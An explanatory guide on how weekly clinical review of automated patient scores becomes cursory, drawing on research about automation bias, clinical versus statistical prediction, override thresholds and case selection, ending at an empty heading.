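# Weekly clinical review of automated scores: how it becomes cursory and how to keep it a real check

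## What a weekly review is and when it counts as cursory

Many hospitals, clinics and public agencies use software to score the people they serve and have clinical staff check the results afterwards, often once a week. A score is the number or category that an automated system gives a patient, such as a 23% risk of readmission or a funding level for home care. It takes effect only at a threshold, the cutoff that turns a score into a decision. If the threshold for a programme is 30%, a patient at 30% gets a place and a patient at 29% does not. A weekly review is a regular session in which clinical staff check those decisions and may change them. An override is a reviewer's decision that replaces the one the score implies.

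Thresholds discard information, sometimes at the staff's request. *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning* describes a suicide-risk tool that its developers built with Native American care providers. The model produced a continuous probability, but all the case managers thought of risk as something a person either has or doesn't have, so the developers converted the probability into a yes-or-no status. Anyone who reads only the status can't tell a person barely over the threshold from a person far over it.

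*Multistage machine learning model for automated referral triage in pain medicine* proposes software that books the procedure with the highest predicted probability, unless the probabilities are very close. In that case, it sends the referral to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who makes the final decision. This helps with close cases, but only a wider review would catch errors where the wrong procedure has a clearly higher probability. Under the plan, staff would review every recommendation, at least in the first phase.

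In an invented example, a clinic's system makes 120 scored decisions a week. Six are wrong, but nobody at the clinic knows which ones or how many there are. A senior clinician and two medical students meet for one hour a week to review the decisions. If they go through the whole list together, they have 30 seconds per case.

### Why organisations set one up

The most obvious reason is volume. *Timely Interventions for Children with ADHD through Web-Based Monitoring Algorithms* describes clinicians who collected symptom questionnaires from parents between visits. Reading every questionnaire immediately could have overwhelmed them. An algorithm flagged those that suggested acute trouble, a median of 8% of each clinician's completed questionnaires, and the rest could wait. Workload reductions can be large in hospital medicine too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the Swedish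 MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography, in which screen-reading workload fell by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

Utah allows the company Doctronic to pilot an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, a response to provider shortages and cost barriers, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists lighter clinician workload as a possible benefit. About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Most of the saving in an arrangement like this comes only when the review is reduced, so the pressure to reduce it exists from the day the organisation writes its business case.

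A weekly review can also provide legal cover, which is easy to confuse with safety. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but argues that this policy rests on a "fragile assumption" about what clinicians can catch. European law goes further and makes healthcare facilities designate qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off, according to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*. Those duties are not yet in force, because an amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

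A signature provides some legal cover even if nobody read the case, but a review improves safety only if it leads to changes in wrong decisions. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* makes the same distinction for AI scribes, programs that draft consultation notes, noting that a clinician can be formally responsible for checking a note and still be poorly placed to spot what the program left out.

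### The nearest documented cases

A handful of web and PubMed searches in October 2026 found no published study of a weekly meeting, partly staffed by medical students, that checks decisions a score has already produced. This is weak evidence that none exists.

The closest match is Population Rounding, a weekly session at Duke University's health system described in *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease* (Wang, Hogg and colleagues, 2023). Every week, an algorithm picked out more than 1,000 patients who probably had peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Staff gave priority to patients with an upcoming primary care appointment. After a preliminary screen, an interdisciplinary team discussed about 20 of them in a 60-minute video call, or about three minutes per patient. About two-thirds of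 the patients discussed received an intervention, usually through a personal message to the primary care doctor.

The numbers resemble those of the invented clinic, but the Duke team had a different job. It decided what to do for patients the algorithm had flagged and did not look for patients the algorithm had wrongly passed over. No decision stood by default if the team ran out of time. The same is true of an oncology scheme in *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations*, where clinicians could view a list of up to six patients who were due in the coming week and had the highest predicted risk of dying within six months.

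The nearest case involving students is a Dutch eye service described in *The TeleTriageTeam, Offering Continuity of Personalized Care Through Telemedicine*, though no algorithm scored its patients. Optometry students read the records, telephoned the patients, worked through a checklist and proposed whether to keep, bring forward, postpone or cancel each appointment. An ophthalmologist made the final decision.

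Most of the evidence on whether such a review works therefore comes from related settings: experiments in which clinicians read cases with an automated aid (one of them with a failing heart-sound system), child welfare agencies that score reports of maltreatment, health insurers, and aged care. This evidence transfers imperfectly because, for instance, a clinician in an experiment usually works alone and can disagree with the automated aid without offending a colleague.

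### What makes a review cursory

A review is cursory if it would pass a wrong decision about as readily as a right one, however long it takes. A nurse who knows that a "low-risk" patient collapsed yesterday can see in five seconds that the decision is wrong, and that is a sound review. But if a doctor spends ten minutes looking for reasons why the score must be right, the review checks almost nothing.

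Nor does it help much to count how often reviewers agree with the score. Here are four ways the hour at the invented clinic could go:

| What the reviewers do | Wrong decisions changed (of 6) | Right decisions changed (of 114) | Agreement with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Override six cases at random | 0.3 on average | 5.7 on average | 95% |
| Find four errors, spoil two right decisions | 4 | 2 | 95% |
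| Find every error | 6 | 0 | 95% |

The top two rows both describe cursory reviews. Reviewers who override at random seem active, and their override rate matches the true error rate, but they have the same 5% chance of changing a wrong decision as a right one. In the third row, reviewers have a 67% chance of changing a wrong decision and less than a 2% chance of changing a right one. The gap between those two chances distinguishes a real check from a cursory one, and the agreement column does not show it.

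This matters in practice because Utah uses the rate of agreement between clinicians and AI to decide when to reduce review. In a second pilot, the company Legion Health uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a clinician to review the first 250 requests before completion and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by monthly random samples. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion must reach more than 98% agreement to leave the first stage and 99% to leave the second. This is a reasonable test of the AI if the clinicians read the cases. The system at the invented clinic, with its 5% error rate, would miss the first threshold if reviewers caught every error, but would pass both if they signed everything.

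TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months, the physicians reviewing Doctronic's AI agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, so they were not simply approving every case. But these figures don't show whether the 9% were the right renewals to stop, or how many of the 91% were bad. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

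### Four conditions for changing a wrong decision

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told his story in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An automated sepsis alert came up for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and under the hospital's protocol that meant intravenous fluids at once. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, because of the alert. He refused. The order changed only when a physician overheard the argument, stepped in and prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case, but it contains everything that a review needs in order to change a wrong decision:

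1. The reviewer has information that the score lacks.
2. The reviewer notices that this information conflicts with the decision.
3. The reviewer can justify the disagreement to others.
4. The reviewer has the authority to make the change stick.

Hart had the information, noticed the conflict and gave a sound clinical reason for his objection. He lacked the authority, and his objection might have had no effect if a physician had not happened to pass by.

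A review can fail just as completely at any other point, including the information reviewers have. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse the electronic record and miss things like how patients walk and answer questions. The case managers in the suicide-risk project likewise relied on seeing a client cry or the state of the home. People at the bedside or in the home know these things, but three reviewers in a meeting room may have only the record, which is roughly what the system had.

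A reviewer can have all the contrary facts on the screen and still not notice that they conflict with the score. In The Hospitalist's *AI alerts versus clinical judgment*, a physician describes having stopped asking what might be happening with the patient and started asking why the alert had fired. Sometimes there is no conflict to notice, because the reviewer's first impression and the score are wrong in the same direction. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such "false confirmation" produces errors in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

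To illustrate the burden of justification, Toro-Tobon describes a thyroid nodule that looks like a harmless cyst to the specialist but that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient has a biopsy that may be unnecessary. To reject it, the specialist must write down the reasons, reassure the patient and be liable if the tool turns out to be right. A reviewer can therefore be fairly sure that a score is wrong and still let it stand because that is easier.

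The review corrects a wrong decision only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that at the invented clinic each condition holds in 80% of the wrong cases in which the earlier ones held. The chance that the review corrects a wrong decision is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so it corrects two or three of the six errors even though every part of the process works fairly well. If the students have no authority and the senior clinician never looks at their cases, the chance for those cases is zero, however much the students know.

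*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what an institution should settle before it claims to have human oversight: who reviews, when, with what information and scope for independent judgement, with what power to override, and how they document it. The list includes most of the four conditions in some form. It omits noticing, and probably could not have included it, because an institution can set rules about who sees the chart, but no rule can make a reviewer notice the problem in it.

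### Automation bias, reasoned trust and alert fatigue

A failure to notice is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots work with automated cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error. Crews make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automation didn't warn them, and errors of commission when they follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradict. In a clinic, staff make an error of omission if nobody looks at a sick patient who got a low score, and an error of commission if they send someone for treatment because of a high score, against the evidence in the notes. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and linked the bias to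 attention, which people withdraw from checking when other tasks compete for it. They found the bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, so adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error.

Medical studies suggest the same, though the evidence is less certain than the term's popularity implies. Sánchez found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. However, Sánchez judged that this evidence comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

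A reviewer can accept a score without being biased. They have good reason to accept it if they know how well the system performs on similar patients, have looked at the case and see nothing against the decision. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who otherwise defend clinical judgement against algorithms, hold that clinicians fail in a professional duty if they decline without justification to use a tool proven to reduce error. Sánchez distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance by what the clinician does. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the clinician anchors on the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez proposes these as the two ends of a scale but has not tested it. An auditor can learn little from a signature alone,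 because both kinds of reviewer sign.

Clinicians with alert fatigue stop giving the output any weight, whereas those with automation bias give it too much. *Timely Interventions for Children with ADHD through Web-Based Monitoring Algorithms* warns that frequent, clinically insignificant alerts desensitise clinicians until they fail to respond to the ones that matter. One clinician told Wang and colleagues that when pop-ups appear in a chart three times over, "I just close them".

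On a ward, a clinician who trusts the system blindly follows its alerts, while one who has stopped paying attention ignores them, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. They are hard to tell apart in a weekly review because the score's decision stands unless somebody changes it. Either reviewer would let every decision on the list take effect.

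## Deciding what reviewers can add to the score

If reviewers had nothing to add to the score, the right policy would be to let every decision on the list take effect. An organisation therefore has to work out what its reviewers can contribute before it chooses cases or sets the length of the meeting. Research on this goes back to the 1950s, and much of it supports leaving the score alone.

### The case for deferring to the score

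In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference, and makes a judgement. In the statistical or mechanical method, an equation combines the facts and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found that the equations did at least as well in nearly every comparison available to him. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, drew on 136 comparisons and judged the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one. These findings probably apply to a weekly review too, since it is a kind of case conference.

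Equations have a modest average advantage over clinical judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put it at about 10% in accuracy. The equations did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even equal accuracy counts against the review, because the review takes up clinicians' time.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discussed the situation closest to a weekly review, in which the clinician sees the equation's answer and may depart from it. Clinicians who could do this made too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. This is plausible, because nearly every patient has something unusual about them, and an unusual detail feels like a reason for an exception whether or not it affects the outcome. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that clinicians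 might do better if they overrode the equation less often, but said that nobody had tested this properly.

The problem is worse because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones. The invented clinic makes 114 right decisions a week and six wrong ones. If its reviewers wrongly overturn one in ten of the right decisions, they introduce about 11 errors a week and can correct at most six.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a blunter modern version of the argument, a *JAMA* essay in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors say they expect that doctors correcting a better AI system will usually make its results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI but worsened them when the AI alone did better.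 They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One cause they propose is algorithm aversion, the tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate.

The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have business interests in medical AI. The simulation matters more here because the doctor and the system generally have the same facts in a written test case. The doctor can contribute only a different way of combining them, and Meehl's equations were already good at combining facts. A real reviewer may know something that the system was never given.

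### Facts that never reached the score

Meehl himself described the standard exception. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the equation. In a broken-leg case, the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the score does not take into account. For the sepsis alert, the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw below his patient's collarbone was such a fact.

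Better modelling doesn't always remove these cases, because a fact can be decisive for one patient but too rare in the data to be given a weight in the equation. But few of the exceptions reviewers think of are broken legs. A broken leg is a definite fact with an obvious bearing on the outcome, whereas "she sounded low on the phone" might mean very little.

The best-known evidence that staff can catch a real system's mistakes comes from an accident in child protection. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible child maltreatment. The score came from county records, and staff used it alongside the caller's account when deciding whether to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to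 investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zeros, so staff had been seeing the wrong score for some families.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores staff saw. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, families with the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. The results of the investigations suggest that staff chose well. After a visit, social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

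Staff did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they rejected the label in 43% of the cases where it was wrong and in somewhat less than 34% of the cases where it was right. That gap is much narrower than the one for understated scores.

This was an easier test than most reviewers face. Many of the errors were small, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have displayed, even if it was right about the child. Staff could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Reviewers whose only view of a patient is a summary built from the same faulty data would have had little chance of catching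 the errors.

The Allegheny study is now dated, but a stronger one has followed. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial at another child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could also consult a score from 1 to 20. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The score predicted how likely a child was to end up in foster care, but the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. They seem to have judged instead whether an investigation would help.

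Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams given the score did better than the score would have done alone. They inferred this indirectly, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a comparison group of families for whom the algorithm made every decision. The tool's developer also helped lead the research programme that included the trial. These teams used the score to make a first decision, which is more active than checking a list of decisions that stand unless someone objects.

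### A test among patients with the same score

Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to rate patients who arrive at emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The score runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine items, including blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and fainting. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) took the records of 3,617 patients with this kind of bleeding at three hospitals and treated each doctor's decision to admit or discharge as a prediction. They counted a patient as having needed admission if the patient required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

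The first test compared patients with identical scores. The score can't distinguish between these patients, so if the doctors' decisions still track who does badly, the doctors must be using something the score leaves out. At most values of the score, the decisions did track the outcomes.

A better formula might have extracted the same signal from the same nine items, so the researchers ran a harder test. They used part of the data to sort patients into groups that no formula of a certain kind could usefully split any further. They call such a group indistinguishable. Write X for the recorded facts and Y for the outcome. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every formula f of that kind,

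|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, and α is a small tolerance. Put simply, within the group, none of the formulas' predictions have more than a faint connection with what happens. The formulas here were decision trees with at most three levels of questions, and the procedure produced seven groups. Among 724 patients whom the researchers had kept out of the sorting, the doctors' decisions were still informative within groups.

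So the doctors knew something. Whether they decided better than the score is another matter. These are the results for 1,000 patients, calculated from the rates that Alur and colleagues report, of whom about 420 needed admission:

| Who is admitted | Sent home but needed admission | Admitted needlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | about 4 | about 440 | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | about 4 | about 470 | 53% |
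| Everyone scoring above 2 | about 13 | about 330 | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | about 113 | about 93 | 79% |

The doctors' decisions are much less accurate than the cutoff of 7. But with that cutoff, about 109 more patients who needed a bed are sent home, and about 350 fewer are admitted needlessly. If sending home a patient who needs a bed is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, the doctors' decisions are better. Defenders of the score can point to the second row, where a very cautious cutoff does almost as well as the doctors without any doctor's judgement.

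Adding the doctors' judgement to the predictions for everyone did not reduce the average error by a statistically significant amount, but it helped more in some groups than in others. One policy the researchers tried left the decision to doctors in one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. It cut the admission rate among patients who could have gone home from 77% to 54%, but it caught only 97.4% of those who needed a bed, below the 99% minimum set by clinical consensus.

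The lesson for a weekly review is to find out where reviewers' knowledge matters and spend the hour there. The emergency doctors had also examined their patients, whereas reviewers at a weekly meeting often have not.

A formula can also set how much weight to give human judgement. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues (2022) built a model to predict which transplant patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The model was more accurate than the medical experts they surveyed, and combining it with the experts' intuition worked better than either alone. This fits Meehl's results well, since people supply the information and an equation combines it. If reviewers keep giving the same good reason for overriding a score, a clinic could do something similar by adding that reason to the score.

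### When an override is worth making

The emergency figures show that counting mistakes is not enough, because some mistakes cost much more than others. A reviewer can take this into account with three quantities:

- p is the chance that the override is right, given the score and what the reviewer saw.
- b is the harm that the override avoids if it is right.
- c is the harm that it causes if it is wrong.

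On average, an override avoids p × b of harm and causes (1 − p) × c. It is worth making when the first amount is larger:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c, so the reviewer should override when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a patient at the invented clinic falls just below the threshold for a support programme, and a reviewer is deciding whether to give her a place anyway. Denying her a place she needs does 9 units of harm, while giving her one she doesn't need wastes 1 unit. The override is therefore worthwhile if the chance that she needs the place is above 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. A reviewer who makes ten overrides like this and is right about two prevents 18 units of harm and wastes 8, so the clinic is better off even though eight of the ten overrides were wrong.

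In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl counted right and wrong changes, but a count is the correct test only when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If they don't, reviewers can make more wrong changes than right ones and still do more good than harm. The same applies to the override yield, the share of overrides that later evidence shows to have been right. A yield of 20% would be poor at a bar of 50% but good at a bar of 10%.

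How sure a reviewer should be before overriding a score also depends on the direction of the override. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, overriding the AI tool spares the patient a biopsy if the specialist is right and delays cancer treatment if the specialist is wrong. If the delay is nine times as bad as avoiding the biopsy is good (b = 1, c = 9), the specialist should be more than 90% sure.

At the invented clinic, 5% of decisions are wrong, so before a reviewer reads a case, the odds that its decision is wrong are 1 to 19. Each new finding multiplies those odds by its frequency among wrong decisions divided by its frequency among right ones. To reach a bar of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a finding must be 19/9 (about 2.1) times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones.

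| Harm avoided if right (b) | Harm caused if wrong (c) | Bar for p | How many times as common the finding must be among wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | about 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 171 |

A broken leg meets all three requirements, while a vague impression might meet the first but almost certainly won't meet the other two. The table assumes a 5% error rate for every type of decision. A clinic that knows its own rate for each type should use those rates instead.

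The rule has weaknesses. Reviewers have to estimate p themselves, and those who see too many exceptions will guess too high. Places may also be limited, in which case c has to include the harm to the patient who loses one. In Allegheny, staff investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the score was introduced, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has resources for. And b and c are value judgements, which the organisation should settle in advance. Otherwise each reviewer will apply their own threshold, and patients with the same facts will get different decisions depending on who reviews their case.

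### Replacing case-by-case review

Some critics think organisations should stop relying on reviewers to catch errors case by case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone sign off. Stricter policies demand meaningful oversight, but Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide it. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. Having a reviewer also reassures the public and gives managers someone to blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues raise a similar complaint about medicine, where they see responsibility for safety moving from developers to doctors.

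Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It must show that the use crosses no ethical red line, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must also provide experimental evidence that they can do so, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and must keep monitoring after launch. Second, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it.

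Many patient scores will involve a fairly reliable algorithm and a decision that needs a lot of discretion. For this category, Green's default is to have people decide and to use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. In a weekly review, by contrast, the default is usually the score's decision.

There are good objections to parts of this. Green says that if an algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should fix the algorithm or drop it, but no developer can anticipate every broken-leg case. Green also mentions the Allegheny result only briefly and contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts less accurate. The later trial by Grimon and Mills is harder to discount. It weakens his pessimism about reviewers but supports his demand for proof, because it is the type of evidence he wants agencies to have. Public approval also suits a government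 agency better than a private clinic.

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate AI recommendations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He wants medicine to depend less on individual clinicians. For now, he would give them clear, limited roles, with training and continuing support. Eventually, he wants regulators to test whether a system works with minimal clinical oversight, and experts to follow up with spot checks and audits of random samples.

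This would free a lot of clinical time, and an audit can reveal patterns that no single case shows. But an audit protects future patients better than current ones. If the invented clinic replaced its review with an audit of ten random decisions a week, the sample would include one of the six wrong decisions every other week on average, and the other wrong decisions would take effect. Prior testing doesn't fully solve this problem either. Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building. Each hospital would need to test locally, and Price acknowledges that many smaller or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff and equipment to do so.

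A clinic can keep its meeting and still adopt Green's rule that the review needs evidence to support it and Price's idea that reviewers need a clear and limited job.

### What to write down before the first meeting

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a child protection agency where it was unusually easy to define what reviewers added to the score. The score drew on 460 pieces of information, mostly about the family's history, but by design it ignored the allegation that had just come in. The screening teams, which met for an hour to discuss up to four referrals, read that allegation. Even so, access to the score changed decisions only modestly, mainly for low-risk families, and the effect faded over time.

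Most clinics will have to work harder to define the job. They should write down which errors they expect reviewers to catch and what information would reveal each one. For the invented clinic, the page might look like this:

| Error | What would reveal it | Who should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a wrong or missing value | The original record, next to the values the system used | Reviewers |
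| Something decisive happened after the system calculated the score | Notes and messages from the past few days | Reviewers |
| The score has no input for a decisive fact | Someone who has recently met or spoken to the patient | Reviewers, if they can reach that person |
| The score predicts risk, but the programme would not help this patient | A clinician's knowledge of the patient and the programme | Reviewers |
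| Scores run too low for a whole group of patients | Outcomes for many patients over months | An audit |

The page should also give the values of b and c for each type of decision and the resulting bar. It should list what is outside the reviewers' role, such as reweighing blood pressure and age when the score has already combined them, because the evidence since Meehl favors statistical formulas over human judgment for that task.

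The second column will probably cause the most trouble. At the invented clinic, a senior clinician and two students work from the electronic record, and if the system has already processed all of it, they are unlikely to find a fact it missed. The clinic could ask a student to telephone some of the patients beforehand, or invite a nurse who knows them. If it can do neither, it should take that error off the reviewers' list and tell whoever is responsible for the system that nobody is checking for it.

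## Choosing the cases and allowing enough time

The reviewers at the invented clinic have 60 minutes for 120 decisions, or 30 seconds each. That is enough to read a name, a score and perhaps the last line of a note. Most of the errors on the clinic's list would show up in phone messages, letters and original test results, which nobody can open in 30 seconds. If the reviewers instead spent five minutes on each case, they could read 12 properly in the hour, but the other 108 decisions would take effect unread.

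Suppose the clinic draws the 12 cases at random. The sample misses all six wrong decisions only if every one of them is among the 108 unread cases. The chance of that for one wrong decision is 108/120. If it is there, 107 unread places remain among the other 119, so the chance for the next is 107/119, and so on:

108/120 × 107/119 × 106/118 × 105/117 × 104/116 × 103/115 ≈ 0.52

The sample therefore has about a 48% chance of including at least one wrong decision. In slightly more than half of all weeks, even perfectly careful reviewers would find no errors, because the sample would contain none.

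The random sample contains 0.6 wrong decisions a week on average, while the whole list contains six. If careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the sample, reviewers who skim the whole list need to catch only 8% to correct as many. Skimmers also see ten times as many right decisions that they could change by mistake, and at 30 seconds a case they would be acting mostly on vague impressions. Even so, careful review of a random sample may correct no more errors than a rushed review of every case, so the clinic needs to select cases where errors are more likely.

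### Which twelve cases to read

The table below assumes that 90 of the clinic's 120 patients are rated low-risk and that four of the six wrong decisions are about these patients. Fifteen patients score close to the threshold, and the decision is wrong for one of them. For 12 patients, something in the notes conflicts with the decision, and the decision is wrong for three of them. Some patients are in more than one group.

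| Cases read | Wrong decisions among them, on average | Errors this can reveal | Errors this cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120, at 30 seconds each | 6 | Those visible on a summary screen, such as a patient who has moved away | Anything that takes reading |
| 12 at random | 0.6 | Any kind, including kinds nobody expected | Rare kinds, possibly for months |
| 12 near the threshold | 0.8 | Small mistakes in the data that tip the decision | Large mistakes that put the score far from the threshold |
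| 12 with conflicting notes | 3 | Decisive facts that someone wrote down | Facts that nobody wrote down |
| 12 rated low-risk | 0.5 | Patients wrongly passed over | Patients wrongly given a place |

Mistakes usually matter least in cases near the threshold, although these are a popular choice for review and the only ones that the pain clinic software described earlier sends to staff. If the threshold is in the right place, a patient exactly on it has about as much to gain from the programme as the place costs, so either decision is reasonable. Reviewing only these cases would also miss a patient who scores 4% because the system treated a missing test as normal, but who should have scored 60%.

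The same is true of any list the system generates itself. According to TechTarget, the Doctronic AI in Utah referred 28% of renewal requests to a physician because of complications or a need for new laboratory work, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. The referrals are useful, but any harmful renewals are among the other 72% of requests, which triggered none of the system's warning rules.

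Choosing records whose notes conflict with the score does best in the table only because the example puts half of the errors there. A real clinic would have to check whether that is true and find a way to identify the conflicts. A student who spent two minutes on each record would need four hours a week. A simple search could instead pick out patients with an emergency visit, a fall or a new diagnosis since the system calculated the score. Either method selects more patients who see clinicians often, because those who rarely come in have few notes that could conflict with the score.

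A set of 12 low-risk cases contains the fewest errors, but those errors can be the most harmful. In the earlier example, wrongly refusing a place did 9 units of harm and wrongly giving one did 1 unit. On those figures, 12 low-risk cases contain about 4.8 units of avoidable harm, compared with 3.8 for 12 cases drawn from the whole list.

A sensible split for the invented clinic might be eight cases with conflicting notes, two low-risk cases and two drawn at random from the whole list. Only the random cases could reveal errors outside the groups the clinic has chosen to check. If five of the 100 random cases reviewed over 50 weeks are wrong, the system's true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so a clinic that needs a closer estimate should run a separate audit.

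### Why careful people miss rare errors

Research on visual search suggests that errors are also easier to catch when a list contains more of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when they seldom found anything.

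Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects professionals. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Haste may have caused some of the original effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer. Wolfe's group later found, however, that misses persisted with harder images.

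The experiment is only loosely comparable to a weekly review. A reviewer reads notes for minutes and can go back to a case, whereas the volunteers scanned each picture for a few seconds, so reviewers should find errors easier to catch. But the volunteers knew they were looking for tools, while a wrong decision can take almost any form. At the invented clinic 5% of decisions are wrong, which falls between two of the rates Wolfe and colleagues tested, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how many errors the clinic's reviewers would miss. Reviewers probably do miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the volunteers did with tools. In the clinic's 12 cases with conflicting notes, one decision in four is wrong instead of one in 20, so reviewers find errors often enough to keep looking. Seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong score placed among the real ones, would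 raise the rate further.

### What happens at high volume

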